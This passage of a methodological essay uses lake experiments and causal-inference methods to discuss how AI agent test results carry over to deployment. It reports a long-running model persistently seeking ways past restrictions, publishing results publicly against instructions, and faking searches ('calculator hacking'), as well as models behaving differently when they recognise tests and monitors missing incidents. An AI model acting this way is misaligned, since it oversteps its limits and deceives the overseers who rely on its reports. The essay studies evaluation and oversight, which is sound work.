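Turning a treatment on and off can partly make up for the lack of a second lake. In 1971 and 1972 Schindler's team fertilised Lake 304 with phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon, and algae bloomed. In 1973 the team stopped adding only the phosphorus, and the lake recovered almost completely. The team added phosphorus again in 1975, and the algae returned. An unrelated event would have had to coincide with all three changes to produce this pattern.

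Lake 304 was much less useful for predicting how fast polluted lakes would recover. In 1974 Schindler suggested that eutrophication might be solved "simply and swiftly". His 2012 review reports that most lakes in a set of 35 case studies took 10 to 15 years to settle after phosphorus inputs fell, and that full recovery elsewhere could take up to 40 years. Mud enriched by decades of pollution keeps releasing phosphorus, and Lake 304, although a real lake, had received fertiliser for only two years.

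### A prediction made beforehand

Anyone who measures enough things in one lake will find something that changed after the treatment. A change is more convincing if researchers specifically predicted it in advance, because they then have less room to choose a result afterwards.

In theory, a system close to a sudden shift recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should swing more widely. Carpenter and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2011 study. Over three years, they gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake in Michigan, expecting the predators to transform its food web, and used neighbouring Paul Lake for comparison. The warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

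This is stronger evidence than finding the same pattern in old data, although it comes from one manipulated lake. The researchers also knew which change they were causing and roughly what to measure, and someone watching an ordinary lake might not know either.

### What a sandbox shuts out

A sandbox may exclude things that matter to an AI agent much as a bottle excludes the air. This is an inference from lakes to software, and the counterparts are only approximate:

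| Missing from the small experiment | Possible counterpart missing from a sandbox |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from the air | Help, money or published solutions from outside |
| Nitrogen that builds up over years | Notes, permissions and customers' habits that build up over months |
| The prey that trout need | Suppliers, reviewers and other software that the agent relies on |
| Large predators | Competitors and people trying to cheat the agent |

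The distinction between proximate and ultimate limits also seems useful. A restriction that stops an agent during a one-hour test may not stop one that keeps trying for days. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of getting past the restriction in any hour. The restriction will hold in 98 per cent of one-hour tests, but the chance that it fails at least once in 100 hours is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The chance could be higher if the agent learns from each attempt, or lower if it runs out of new things to try.

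OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a problem of this kind. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. Several failures then appeared that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another case, it took steps that could each look acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, which a short test could hardly have shown.

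The unwanted publication happened in a sandbox during an internal evaluation, so earlier tests may have lacked time rather than realism, and a longer sandbox test might have revealed the same persistence. Spivak and colleagues likewise found that time mattered more than volume. The sandbox also leaked, as Lake 226's curtain had, and the leak affected people outside the experiment as well as the experiment itself. Other people entering a public programming contest saw the model's method and used it before OpenAI withdrew the submission, and several later records cite it.

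OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to keep following instructions for longer and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

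This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates, and a few weeks may be too short to reveal a rare failure. OpenAI also made several changes at once. Schindler warns of the same problem in lakes, where if nitrogen and phosphorus are cut together, nobody can tell whether cutting phosphorus alone would have been enough. A company trying to stop harmful behaviour has good reason not to wait for a cleaner experiment, but it could still replay the old cases afterwards with one safeguard removed at a time. It could run each case more than once, because replays can turn out differently.

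As in the Peter Lake experiment, the company could write down, before widening access, which signs it expects to see before a serious failure, such as a rising number of attempts after each refusal. A comparable group of staff could keep using the previous model, serving as the reference lake, to show whether harder tasks alone would produce the same signs.

### Where the parallel is weak

Ecologists could explain why the bottle experiments failed because they understood how carbon dioxide enters water and could measure the process. No comparable law predicts how quickly an agent will find help or a way past a restriction, so an unexpected failure in the open world doesn't by itself show what the sandbox left out. A model may also infer that it is in an experiment, a problem that doesn't arise with lakes.

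Ecologists accept experiments on one lake because they often have no choice. Researchers can copy an AI agent, so they have less excuse for stopping at one run, but they also have less time to study any one model. *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (2025) reports that the fertilisation of Lake 227, which began in 1969, continues today, whereas few companies will keep the same model in use for even a few years.

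Researchers who study agents also have no equivalent of the Experimental Lakes Area. Schindler's team could turn a remote lake green without disrupting anybody's business, but people depend on real markets. The nearest substitute so far is an office shop with willing customers, which leaves out much of what happens in a larger market.

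## When can a result be carried to a new setting by calculation?

An office shop has an unusual mix of customers, but researchers can sometimes correct for that. If they have measured how an agent deals with each kind of customer and know how common each kind is in a larger market, they can calculate an average for that market. This works only if each kind of customer gets the same treatment and reacts the same way in both places, which researchers cannot check with data from the shop alone.

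### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Suppose researchers want to know whether an instruction makes agents ask before they delete files. Agents may also ask more or less often depending on how long the task is, so the diagram is

instruction → asking ← task length

In ordinary use, companies may add the instruction mainly to long tasks, which would add another arrow, from task length to the instruction. Comparing agents with and without the instruction would then mix up the effects of the instruction and of task length.

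The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing something from changing it. P(asking | instruction) is the share of agents that ask among those that happen to have the instruction. P(asking | do(instruction)) is the share that would ask if a researcher gave it to all of them. Giving every agent the instruction, or assigning it at random, removes every arrow that points to the instruction in the diagram, because task length no longer influences which agents get it.

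Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow means only that there may be a direct effect, while a missing arrow means that there is none.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, extended these diagrams to cover two settings. In their selection diagrams, a square points to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings. A square pointing to task length means that the settings may have different mixes of tasks, and one pointing to asking means that agents may respond differently even given the same instruction and task length. If every variable has a square, the settings may have no mechanism in common, and we can infer nothing about the new setting from the experiment.

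If only task length has a square, researchers can use the transport formula:

effect in the new setting = sum over all z of (effect given z in the old setting × frequency of z in the new setting)

Here z is task length, but it can also stand for several variables together. The formula is valid if the researchers measured z before the treatment and z accounts for every difference between the settings that could affect the outcome. In other words, once they know z and whether an agent got the instruction, knowing the agent's setting would not help them predict whether it asks.

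Suppose that the instruction raises the rate of asking by 30 percentage points in short tasks and 5 points in long ones:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points |
| Deployment | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points |

The estimate of 25 points is correct for the test, but the figure in deployment is 10 points. A company could have calculated this before deployment if it had known what mix of tasks to expect.

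Reweighting can also introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to use in New York. People's language skills differ between the cities, but skills matter only as a sign of age, which nobody measured. The result needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they are the same age and learn the language earlier.

An agent study could go wrong in the same way by recording prompt length instead of task length. Suppose short tasks always have short prompts in the test, but in deployment the company's software adds a page of standard text to most prompts. Then only 20 per cent of deployment prompts are short, although 80 per cent of tasks still are. Reweighting by prompt length would give an effect of 10 points, when the true effect is still 25. The prompt data would look the same if the tasks had become longer, so the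 researchers would have to know why the prompts were longer.

Real diagrams may have many more variables. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for these cases. If the procedure finds no formula for a diagram, none exists without further assumptions, such as that two variables do not interact.

### When agents recognise the test

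Suppose instead that agents follow the instruction more closely in test runs because they recognise every one as a test. In deployment, the instruction raises asking by only 12 points in short tasks and 2 points in long ones. The true effect is then 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points, but the formula still gives 10. No change of weights can correct this, because a weighted average of 30 and 5 is never below 5.

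If agents had failed to recognise some of the test runs, researchers could treat recognition as another variable and reweight by how common it is in deployment. They would need a reliable way to measure it, and whatever made some agents suspicious must affect whether they ask only through that suspicion. If the instruction itself makes agents suspicious, the simple formula no longer applies. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when a treatment affects z, the weights must be the frequencies z would have in the new setting under that treatment. The researchers would therefore need separate weights for agents with and without the instruction.

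They also could not assume that recognition always improves behaviour, because six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use.

### What the calculation requires

Even with the right diagram, researchers need overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the new setting also occurs in the old one. If the test had no long tasks, the formula would require an effect that nobody had measured. A few long tasks are enough in principle, but the estimate will be imprecise. Suppose the test has 1,000 runs, half of them with the instruction, and agents ask in roughly half of all runs. The standard error is about 3.2 points for the test's own mix of tasks and about 5.7 points for the deployment mix, because that estimate depends mostly on the 200 long runs. If the researchers had known the deployment mix beforehand, they could have run 800 long tasks and kept the standard error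 at 3.2 points.

Researchers also need data from both settings on the variables that change the effect. A test's log of task lengths is little use if the company keeps no such record.

The treatment and outcome must be the same too. Telling an agent to "be careful with files" is a different treatment from telling it to ask before every deletion. If the test counts every question the agent asks, but the company counts only those where the agent waits for an answer, they are measuring different outcomes. The agent must also be the same, or at least respond in the same way, which is hard to ensure when companies replace models within months. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this problem "temporal validity" and argues that findings about fast-changing subjects such as the internet can go out of date quickly.

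*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides these concerns into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Whether a feature belongs to the population or the context depends on whether it varied in the experiment. If a test includes short and long tasks, task length belongs to the population, and reweighting can adjust for it. If every run used the same scaffold, the scaffold is part of the context, and reweighting those runs cannot show how agents would behave with another one. Egami and Hartman think differences in treatments and outcomes are especially hard to correct afterwards, so researchers should make both as close as possible to the real ones when designing the experiment.

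### Statistical adjustment and its record

Statisticians and economists had been adjusting for differences in population for years, mostly without diagrams. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005) tried to predict the results of job-training programmes from the results of programmes elsewhere, after adjusting for who took part. When there are many characteristics to adjust for, some combinations hardly ever occur, so Stuart and colleagues (2011) reduced the characteristics to a single number, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would be in the trial. Participants whose characteristics are common in the target population but rare in the trial then get more weight.

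Another method predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment and averages the predictions over the target population. Dahabreh and colleagues (2019) combined the two methods in estimators that, with enough data, give the right answer if either the model of who takes part or the model of outcomes is correct. These estimators still fail if an important characteristic is missing from the data. To choose which characteristics to include, Galiani and Quistorff, in *Assessing External Validity in Practice*, propose a statistical method that selects those that help predict the effect.

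The best test of these methods is to predict a result that researchers already have but leave out of the calculation. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) did this with projects that had repeated the same studies at many sites. It found that differences in participants' measured characteristics explained too little of the variation between sites. An earlier test found that adjusting for such differences gave the right answer on average, but errors that cancel out over many sites can still be large at any one of them. Allcott's predictions about energy reports were also too high, even though he had detailed customer data.

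Adjusting for differences between contexts is harder still because there are so few contexts to compare. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, used the seven trials of small loans that Meager had analysed. They left out one country at a time and tried to predict its result from the other six. They described each country with nine terms based on interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, too few to estimate the effects of nine terms. Adding households in the same countries would make those comparisons more precise but would not increase their number.

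Suppose an agent saves 12 hours more at a company with an engineer and tidy data than at a company with neither. Researchers cannot tell from these two companies how much it would save at a third that has an engineer but messy data, because the engineer might account for all 12 hours or none. If they assume that neither an engineer nor tidy data reduces the savings, and that the two effects add up, they can at least conclude that the agent would save between 0 and 12 hours more at the third company than at the one with neither.

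Boyarsky and colleagues calculated ranges of this kind. For Bosnia, they limited how much each term could matter and assumed that access to credit does not become more valuable as credit gets more expensive. The range still included both gains and losses. When they also assumed that no squared or combined term matters more than any single feature, such as the interest rate, the range for the effect on household revenue narrowed to between 37.1 and 127.3. The trial's estimate, 79.8, falls within it. Under the same assumptions, the range for Morocco was −1,653 to 4,763, although the estimate from the trial there was 80.9, almost the same as Bosnia's.

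The success for Bosnia is fragile. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between about −1,070 and 1,407. Weakening the last assumption or removing any one of the six countries also leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. The method was most useful in Morocco, where it showed that the other trials could not settle the question.

### Does the diagram assume what nobody knows?

One objection is that researchers need to know where two settings differ before they can draw the squares, and this is usually what they are trying to find out. If they already knew that agents respond to an instruction the same way in a test as in use, they would have little reason to doubt that the test result applies in use.

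Pearl and Bareinboim accept that the method requires such knowledge and that people may have only part of it. They reply that researchers still need the analysis to find out which knowledge matters and how much a conclusion depends on what is missing. They also complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing what could go wrong looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

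This reply is partly convincing. The company that expects 25 points in deployment is also assuming that nothing relevant differs, and drawing a diagram would at least have made it justify this. But a diagram can make a guess look like a finding. When researchers disagree about a square, they should report the answer with and without it. In the file-deletion example, they would report 10 points if only the mix of tasks differs, and say that no reliable figure can be calculated if agents also respond differently.

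### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published an attempt to match the contexts a new model will meet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
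2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another model as a grader to count known kinds, and treat each rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

This follows the same logic as the transport formula, although it predicts a rate rather than a treatment effect. Here z in the formula is the conversation so far. Past traffic shows how common each kind of conversation is, and the replay shows how the new model responds to each kind.

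The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. It left out business customers, people who had not let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining conversations.

One comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

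Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation was fairly easy to get because the rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. A stricter test compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better on average. They were more accurate than estimates from the challenging prompts, though only narrowly after the team corrected an error it had found once it knew the results. The team had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

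The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the mix of conversations then matched real use, so any remaining gap came mainly from the replay software. This gap caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a selection diagram, the faulty software would be a square pointing to the reply, and no choice of conversations could have corrected for it. Williams and colleagues suspect the gap came from a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

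### Recognition and simulated tools

The method did much better at not looking like a test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, and also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned grading or oversight:

| | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84 to 76% |

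These figures come from chats, where the new model only has to write a reply. An agent may also run commands, search files or send requests, and it is risky to let an untested model do this on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model therefore simulated the tools' responses. When the simulator had little information, a judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

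The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect flaws that it missed. OpenAI has since written that it needs to keep checking the forecasts against live use as models improve.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64 per cent of the time, the WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, so outsiders can learn something from old public data.

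Even OpenAI can miss rare failures, because something that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A new tool can also lead people to use a model in ways that no past conversation contains, so the overlap between past and new use is missing. Misbehaviour rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between successive models.

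An old agent's records are harder to reuse for long runs than for single replies. Two models can be given the same conversation to reply to, but by the fiftieth step of a task, an agent's situation depends on its own first 49 steps. If a new agent deletes a folder at step 10 that the old one would have kept, the old agent's records don't show what happens next. Researchers can let the new agent continue from step 10 with simulated tools, but each simulated response builds on earlier ones, and small errors may accumulate. They could measure this by using simulated tools to replay an agent's own past runs from different starting points and checking how soon its behaviour departs from what it did in real use.

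## What can be learned from deployed agents without an experiment?

Besides replaying agents' records, researchers can use them to study an event that changed agents in some places but not others. Economists call this a natural experiment if the reason the event reached some places and not others had little to do with the outcome. For example, a supplier might update the model at some companies in March and at the rest in June because its engineers were too busy to update them all at once. Researchers can compare the two groups even though nobody planned a study.

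### An update at some sites and not others

Suppose that a customer-service agent passes 12 per cent of its conversations to a human before a model update and 9 per cent afterwards. At sites without the update, the share falls from 11 to 10 per cent over the same period. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −2 percentage points

The sites without the update serve the same purpose as a reference lake. Comparing the change at the updated sites with the change at these sites prevents bias from lasting differences between the groups, or from a quiet season that affects both equally. The remaining 2 points are the effect of the update only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe what the updated sites would have done without the update, so researchers usually check whether the two groups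 changed similarly in the months before it.

That check cannot detect another change made at the same time as the update. If the company also told agents at the updated sites to try a second answer before calling a human, the 2 points are the joint effect of the new model and the new prompt. A change in the mix of users can be just as misleading. Suppose the agent passes 4 per cent of easy questions and 24 per cent of hard ones to a human. If 40 per cent of questions are hard, the overall rate is 12 per cent, and if 25 per cent are hard, it is 9 per cent. The whole fall at the updated sites could therefore occur even if the agent handled each question as before, perhaps because customers with hard questions had started to phone instead. Comparing the rates for easy and hard questions separately would reveal this, provided the company records which questions are hard.

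The company's reason for updating a site also matters. If it first updates sites that have just had a bad month, their rates will probably improve even if the update does nothing, because a bad month is partly bad luck.

### Three other designs

Regression discontinuity estimates an effect by comparing cases just below and just above a cut-off. Suppose a supplier moves customers to a weaker model after their 500th request in a week. If agents complete 80 per cent of requests just below the limit and 72 per cent of those just above it, the estimated effect of the weaker model is a drop of 8 percentage points. This assumes that nothing else affecting completion changes abruptly at the limit. That assumption fails if customers track their usage and do their hardest work first, so researchers should check whether the difficulty of requests changes at the limit and whether suspiciously many customers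 stop at 499. Even a sound estimate applies only near the cut-off, so it does not cover customers who send few requests.

An instrumental variable changes how much people use an agent but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose that a firm hands out licences in alphabetical order of its offices' names. In the early offices 60 per cent of staff use the agent and finish an average of 11 tasks a week, while in the late ones 20 per cent use it and finish 10. The estimate is

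effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = (11 − 10) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 2.5 tasks a week

for people whose use depended on the order. If the early offices also got a training course that raised output by 0.4 tasks on its own, the correct figure would be only 1.5. The division magnifies any such error. One check is whether the early offices were already doing better before the licences arrived. Instrumental variables also give researchers many choices to make, and List cites evidence from 25 leading journals that selective reporting is worse in studies of naturally occurring data than in experiments, and especially bad with this design.

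An interrupted time series measures one group many times before and after a change, and assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the change. When this method fails, it is usually because something else happened at about the same time. A second series that the change should not affect is a useful check. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares four projects before and after they adopted the coding agent OpenHands. The projects made 151 commits (saved sets of changes) in the six months before adoption and 752 in the five months after, a fivefold rise. The paper rightly presents this comparison as descriptive only. Activity had been flat or minimal before adoption, but without a second series nobody can tell whether it would have risen anyway.

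### Checking the methods against real trials

Researchers can test a non-experimental method by replacing the control group of a randomised trial with a non-randomised comparison group. If the method works, its estimate should be close to the trial's. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with a US programme that gave temporary jobs to long-term welfare recipients, former prisoners and other people who struggled to find work. According to the trial, the programme raised yearly earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

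LaLonde then drew comparison groups from two national surveys. For women, difference-in-differences gave effects between about $2,100 and $3,600, depending on the group. For men, more elaborate adjustments often suggested that the programme had reduced earnings. Part of the problem was that people tend to join such a programme after a run of bad luck. The men's earnings had roughly halved in the year before they joined and would probably have recovered somewhat without help, as would the sites that had just had a bad month.

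His most worrying case involved 118 women from one of the surveys who closely resembled the trainees in background and earlier earnings. The estimate based on them passed the usual checks but was still about $2,100 too high. LaLonde had only one calendar year of earlier earnings to check, and a longer history might have exposed the problem. Even so, a comparison can pass a test of earlier trends and still be wrong.

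Cook, Shadish and Wong (2008) were more optimistic after reviewing 12 later comparisons of this kind. All three studies that used regression discontinuity came close to the trial's result at the cut-off. So did three that matched whole groups, such as schools, on earlier results, and two in which researchers knew how people had entered the programme. The other four gave mixed results or differed from the trial. Cook and colleagues blame poor design for the two clear failures, which is plausible, although it is easier to find faults in a study once you know it got the wrong answer. *Common Cause Research Design* adds that later comparisons also supported interrupted time series with a control series. Evidence-Based Programs, a website about policy evaluation, describes three reviews that disagree about whether even well-designed comparison groups consistently reproduce trial results.

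Online advertising is a harder test, and a closer parallel to AI agents, because software selects who sees what. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 randomised trials of Facebook advertisements to check methods that don't use randomisation. In half of the trials, every such method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. Facebook's software shows advertisements to the people most likely to buy, so those who see one would have bought more than others even without it.

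More data did not solve this problem in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), where non-experimental methods could not reliably estimate the effects of advertisements even with data from 663 trials and over 5,000 facts about each user. In a 2023 version, Gordon and colleagues report that for outcomes such as purchases, the median trial found an increase of 6 per cent, while the median error was 62 percentage points. They suggest that the methods may not work until platforms record what happened in the auction that determined which advertisement was shown. Similarly, a company that sends its easy tickets to an agent would need to record why it sent each ticket where it did.

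### Studies of coding agents

The most detailed study of an agent's adoption in open-source software is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which examines Cursor, the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. The study identified 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025, and treated the file's date as the date of adoption. It matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such file but had similar activity over the previous six months. It used projects that had not yet adopted Cursor, or never did, to predict what each adopter would have done without it, and compared the prediction with what the adopter did.

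In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, lines added rose by 29 per cent, and the number of commits hardly changed. There were lasting increases of 30 per cent in automated warnings about possible faults and 42 per cent in the code's complexity.

The groups followed similar trends before adoption, but the test of this left out the final month because some developers might already have been trying Cursor. A team planning a burst of work might also have started it that month. If teams tend to install a new tool at the start of a big push, some of the first month's surge would have happened without Cursor. The lasting rise in complexity is harder to explain this way, though a big push could also leave more complicated code behind. Some projects in the comparison group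 probably used other AI tools, or Cursor without a settings file, so the study doesn't compare AI with no AI.

These results don't contradict the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured, because a developer can add more code in a month and still take longer on each task.

Employers can see much more than a settings file. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where usage records showed who had tried Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI and who could have but hadn't. Adopters merged about 24 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through the four-month study. Engineers who had already been making at least two pull requests a week had 34 per cent higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had made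 none. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, some of this earlier difference would therefore have looked like an effect of the tool.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, rather than comparing different developers, at a company whose management had issued a "2x" mandate. Many developers adopted AI after the mandate, so adoption depended less on personal taste. But the mandate may also have made people work harder, with or without AI, so the mandate would be a poor instrumental variable for adoption.

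### Which events come close to random?

A company can make a staggered rollout fully random by drawing lots for the order. Alibaba went further and ran a randomised trial of a customer-service agent with 647 workers before giving it to everyone, as *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes. Without a draw, the reason behind each event decides how useful it is:

| Event | Closest to random when | Usual problem |
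|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | The order follows an administrative rule | Keen or troubled sites go first |
| Forced retirement | The supplier sets one date for everyone | Users choose when to switch |
| Outage | A fault hits one region by chance | Heavy demand or a new release causes it |
| Usage limit | The supplier changes it without warning | Only heavy users reach it |
| National ban | Officials act for reasons unrelated to users' work | Some people get round it |
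| Suspension or pause | An outsider orders it unexpectedly | The model's own behaviour triggers it |

Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from the United States, Britain and Canada with those from Australia. It covered 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the tool arrived and the 11 weeks after. The wording changed significantly, but the petitions did no better. Because Australia was the only comparison country, a few unusual weeks in its politics could have distorted the result. *When Less Is More* (2026) has more comparisons because it studied a company that lowered employees' target for using an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100 at different times in different branches. The branches that switched had looked much like the rest beforehand.

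Comparing output before and after a model's retirement can mislead, even though the supplier, rather than the user, sets the date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of thousands of code changes on GitHub, estimates that developers made 82 per cent of their switches away from retired models after the shutdown date, often because something had broken. Output in the first week after a retirement may therefore reflect broken software more than the quality of the new model. Output before a retirement can also be unusual. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini behaved unlike the other models in tests that began two days after OpenAI announced its retirement, and the researchers could not tell why.

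Kim also compared notice periods. Developers made 89 per cent of their switches late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13 per cent when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building agents. Longer notice probably helps, but developers leaving the Assistants API had to rewrite code rather than just change a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead. Google's two-month postponement of the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown is a cleaner comparison. The rate of switching dipped only slightly after the announcement and did not jump at the new date.

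Outages are less random than they seem. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that disruption to Claude clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, when users' work is also likely to be unusual. The outage on 20 April 2026 that cut people off from both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex (eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*) could at most have shown the effect of losing an agent suddenly. This differs from the effect of never having relied on one, because people who work without an agent plan their work differently.

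The best-known ban is Italy's temporary ban on the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023, which Kreitmeir and Raschky used to study programmers on GitHub, as *AI and jobs* (2025) describes. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, though less experienced programmers improved. The ban's main advantage for research is that it affected skilled and unskilled programmers alike, but the study covered only a short period.

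A suspension in June 2026 almost provided a similar comparison for a much stronger model. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign nationals, Americans could have served as the comparison group. Researchers could still compare against customers of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, but those customers had chosen a different model.

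Fable had also been out for only three days before the suspension, and in that time Anthropic dropped some hidden limits on the model's abilities after researchers and developers complained (Goldman, 2026, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The model returned on 1 July with a retrained safety classifier, a program that passes risky requests to a weaker model. Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, ran the same benchmark on launch day and on 4 July. Repeating a benchmark can show whether the service changed, but a change in customers' output could reflect the interruption, the new classifier or both.

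OpenAI's pause of its long-running model is even weaker evidence, because the model's unwanted actions prompted the pause. Any drop in incidents after the model returned could be due to the new safeguards, the smaller group of users, or chance, if incidents had been unusually frequent before the pause.

### What the logs leave out

Most of these studies depend on records that only companies hold. Outsiders have to look for public traces, such as settings files or a line in a commit that credits an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a "non-adopter" in such data may be someone who used an agent but left no trace. If agents help and some of the supposed non-adopters used them, the estimated benefit will be too small. Companies have better data but may publish only flattering results, and few outsiders can check those results.

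Even with complete logs, researchers can count only the misbehaviour they detect. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss some cases, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Suppose that the old and new models each cause 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, but the monitor catches 80 per cent of the old model's and only 50 per cent of the new one's. The recorded rate will fall from 8 to 5 without any improvement in behaviour. Subtracting the trend at sites that kept the old model would not correct this, because the monitor still catches 80 per cent of incidents there.

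The company could check this by having people read a random sample of logs from both periods, including logs the monitor had passed as harmless. But at 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, they would have to read about 1,000 logs from each period to find 10 incidents in each.

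## How can controlled and naturalistic evidence be combined?

The company could find out how often its agent misbehaves by reading more logs, but this would not show why. To find the cause, it could recreate a logged case in a sandbox, change one feature at a time, and check the answer against later logs. Economists have long moved between the lab and the field in this way, and they have also found ways to combine evidence from both in a single estimate.

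### From the laboratory to the market and back

People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found it in laboratory experiments in 1990 and took it to be a fundamental feature of people's preferences. *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?* (List, 2020) describes the field and laboratory studies that followed. List found the effect among inexperienced consumers in a real market, but experienced traders behaved much as standard theory predicts. Tong and colleagues then returned to the laboratory in 2016 and found differences in brain activity between experienced and inexperienced traders.

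The original experiments used students, so they could hardly have shown that trading experience matters, and researchers could not learn what was happening in traders' brains by observing the market. Even if experienced traders behave differently from beginners, experience may not be the cause, because people who hate parting with things may give up trading. To rule this out, researchers would have to give trading experience to some beginners chosen at random.

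OpenAI similarly turned its long-running model's failures into new tests. It reports that improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, although it changed other safeguards at the same time.

### Planning many trials as one

Researchers who work separately tend to measure different things, which makes their results hard to compare. Dunning and colleagues (2019), in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability*, coordinated the design of seven randomised trials in six countries, each meant to give voters information about how their politicians had performed. The teams agreed how to pool the results before they saw any data. They found no evidence overall that such campaigns change how people vote, a result that seven separate teams might have struggled to publish.

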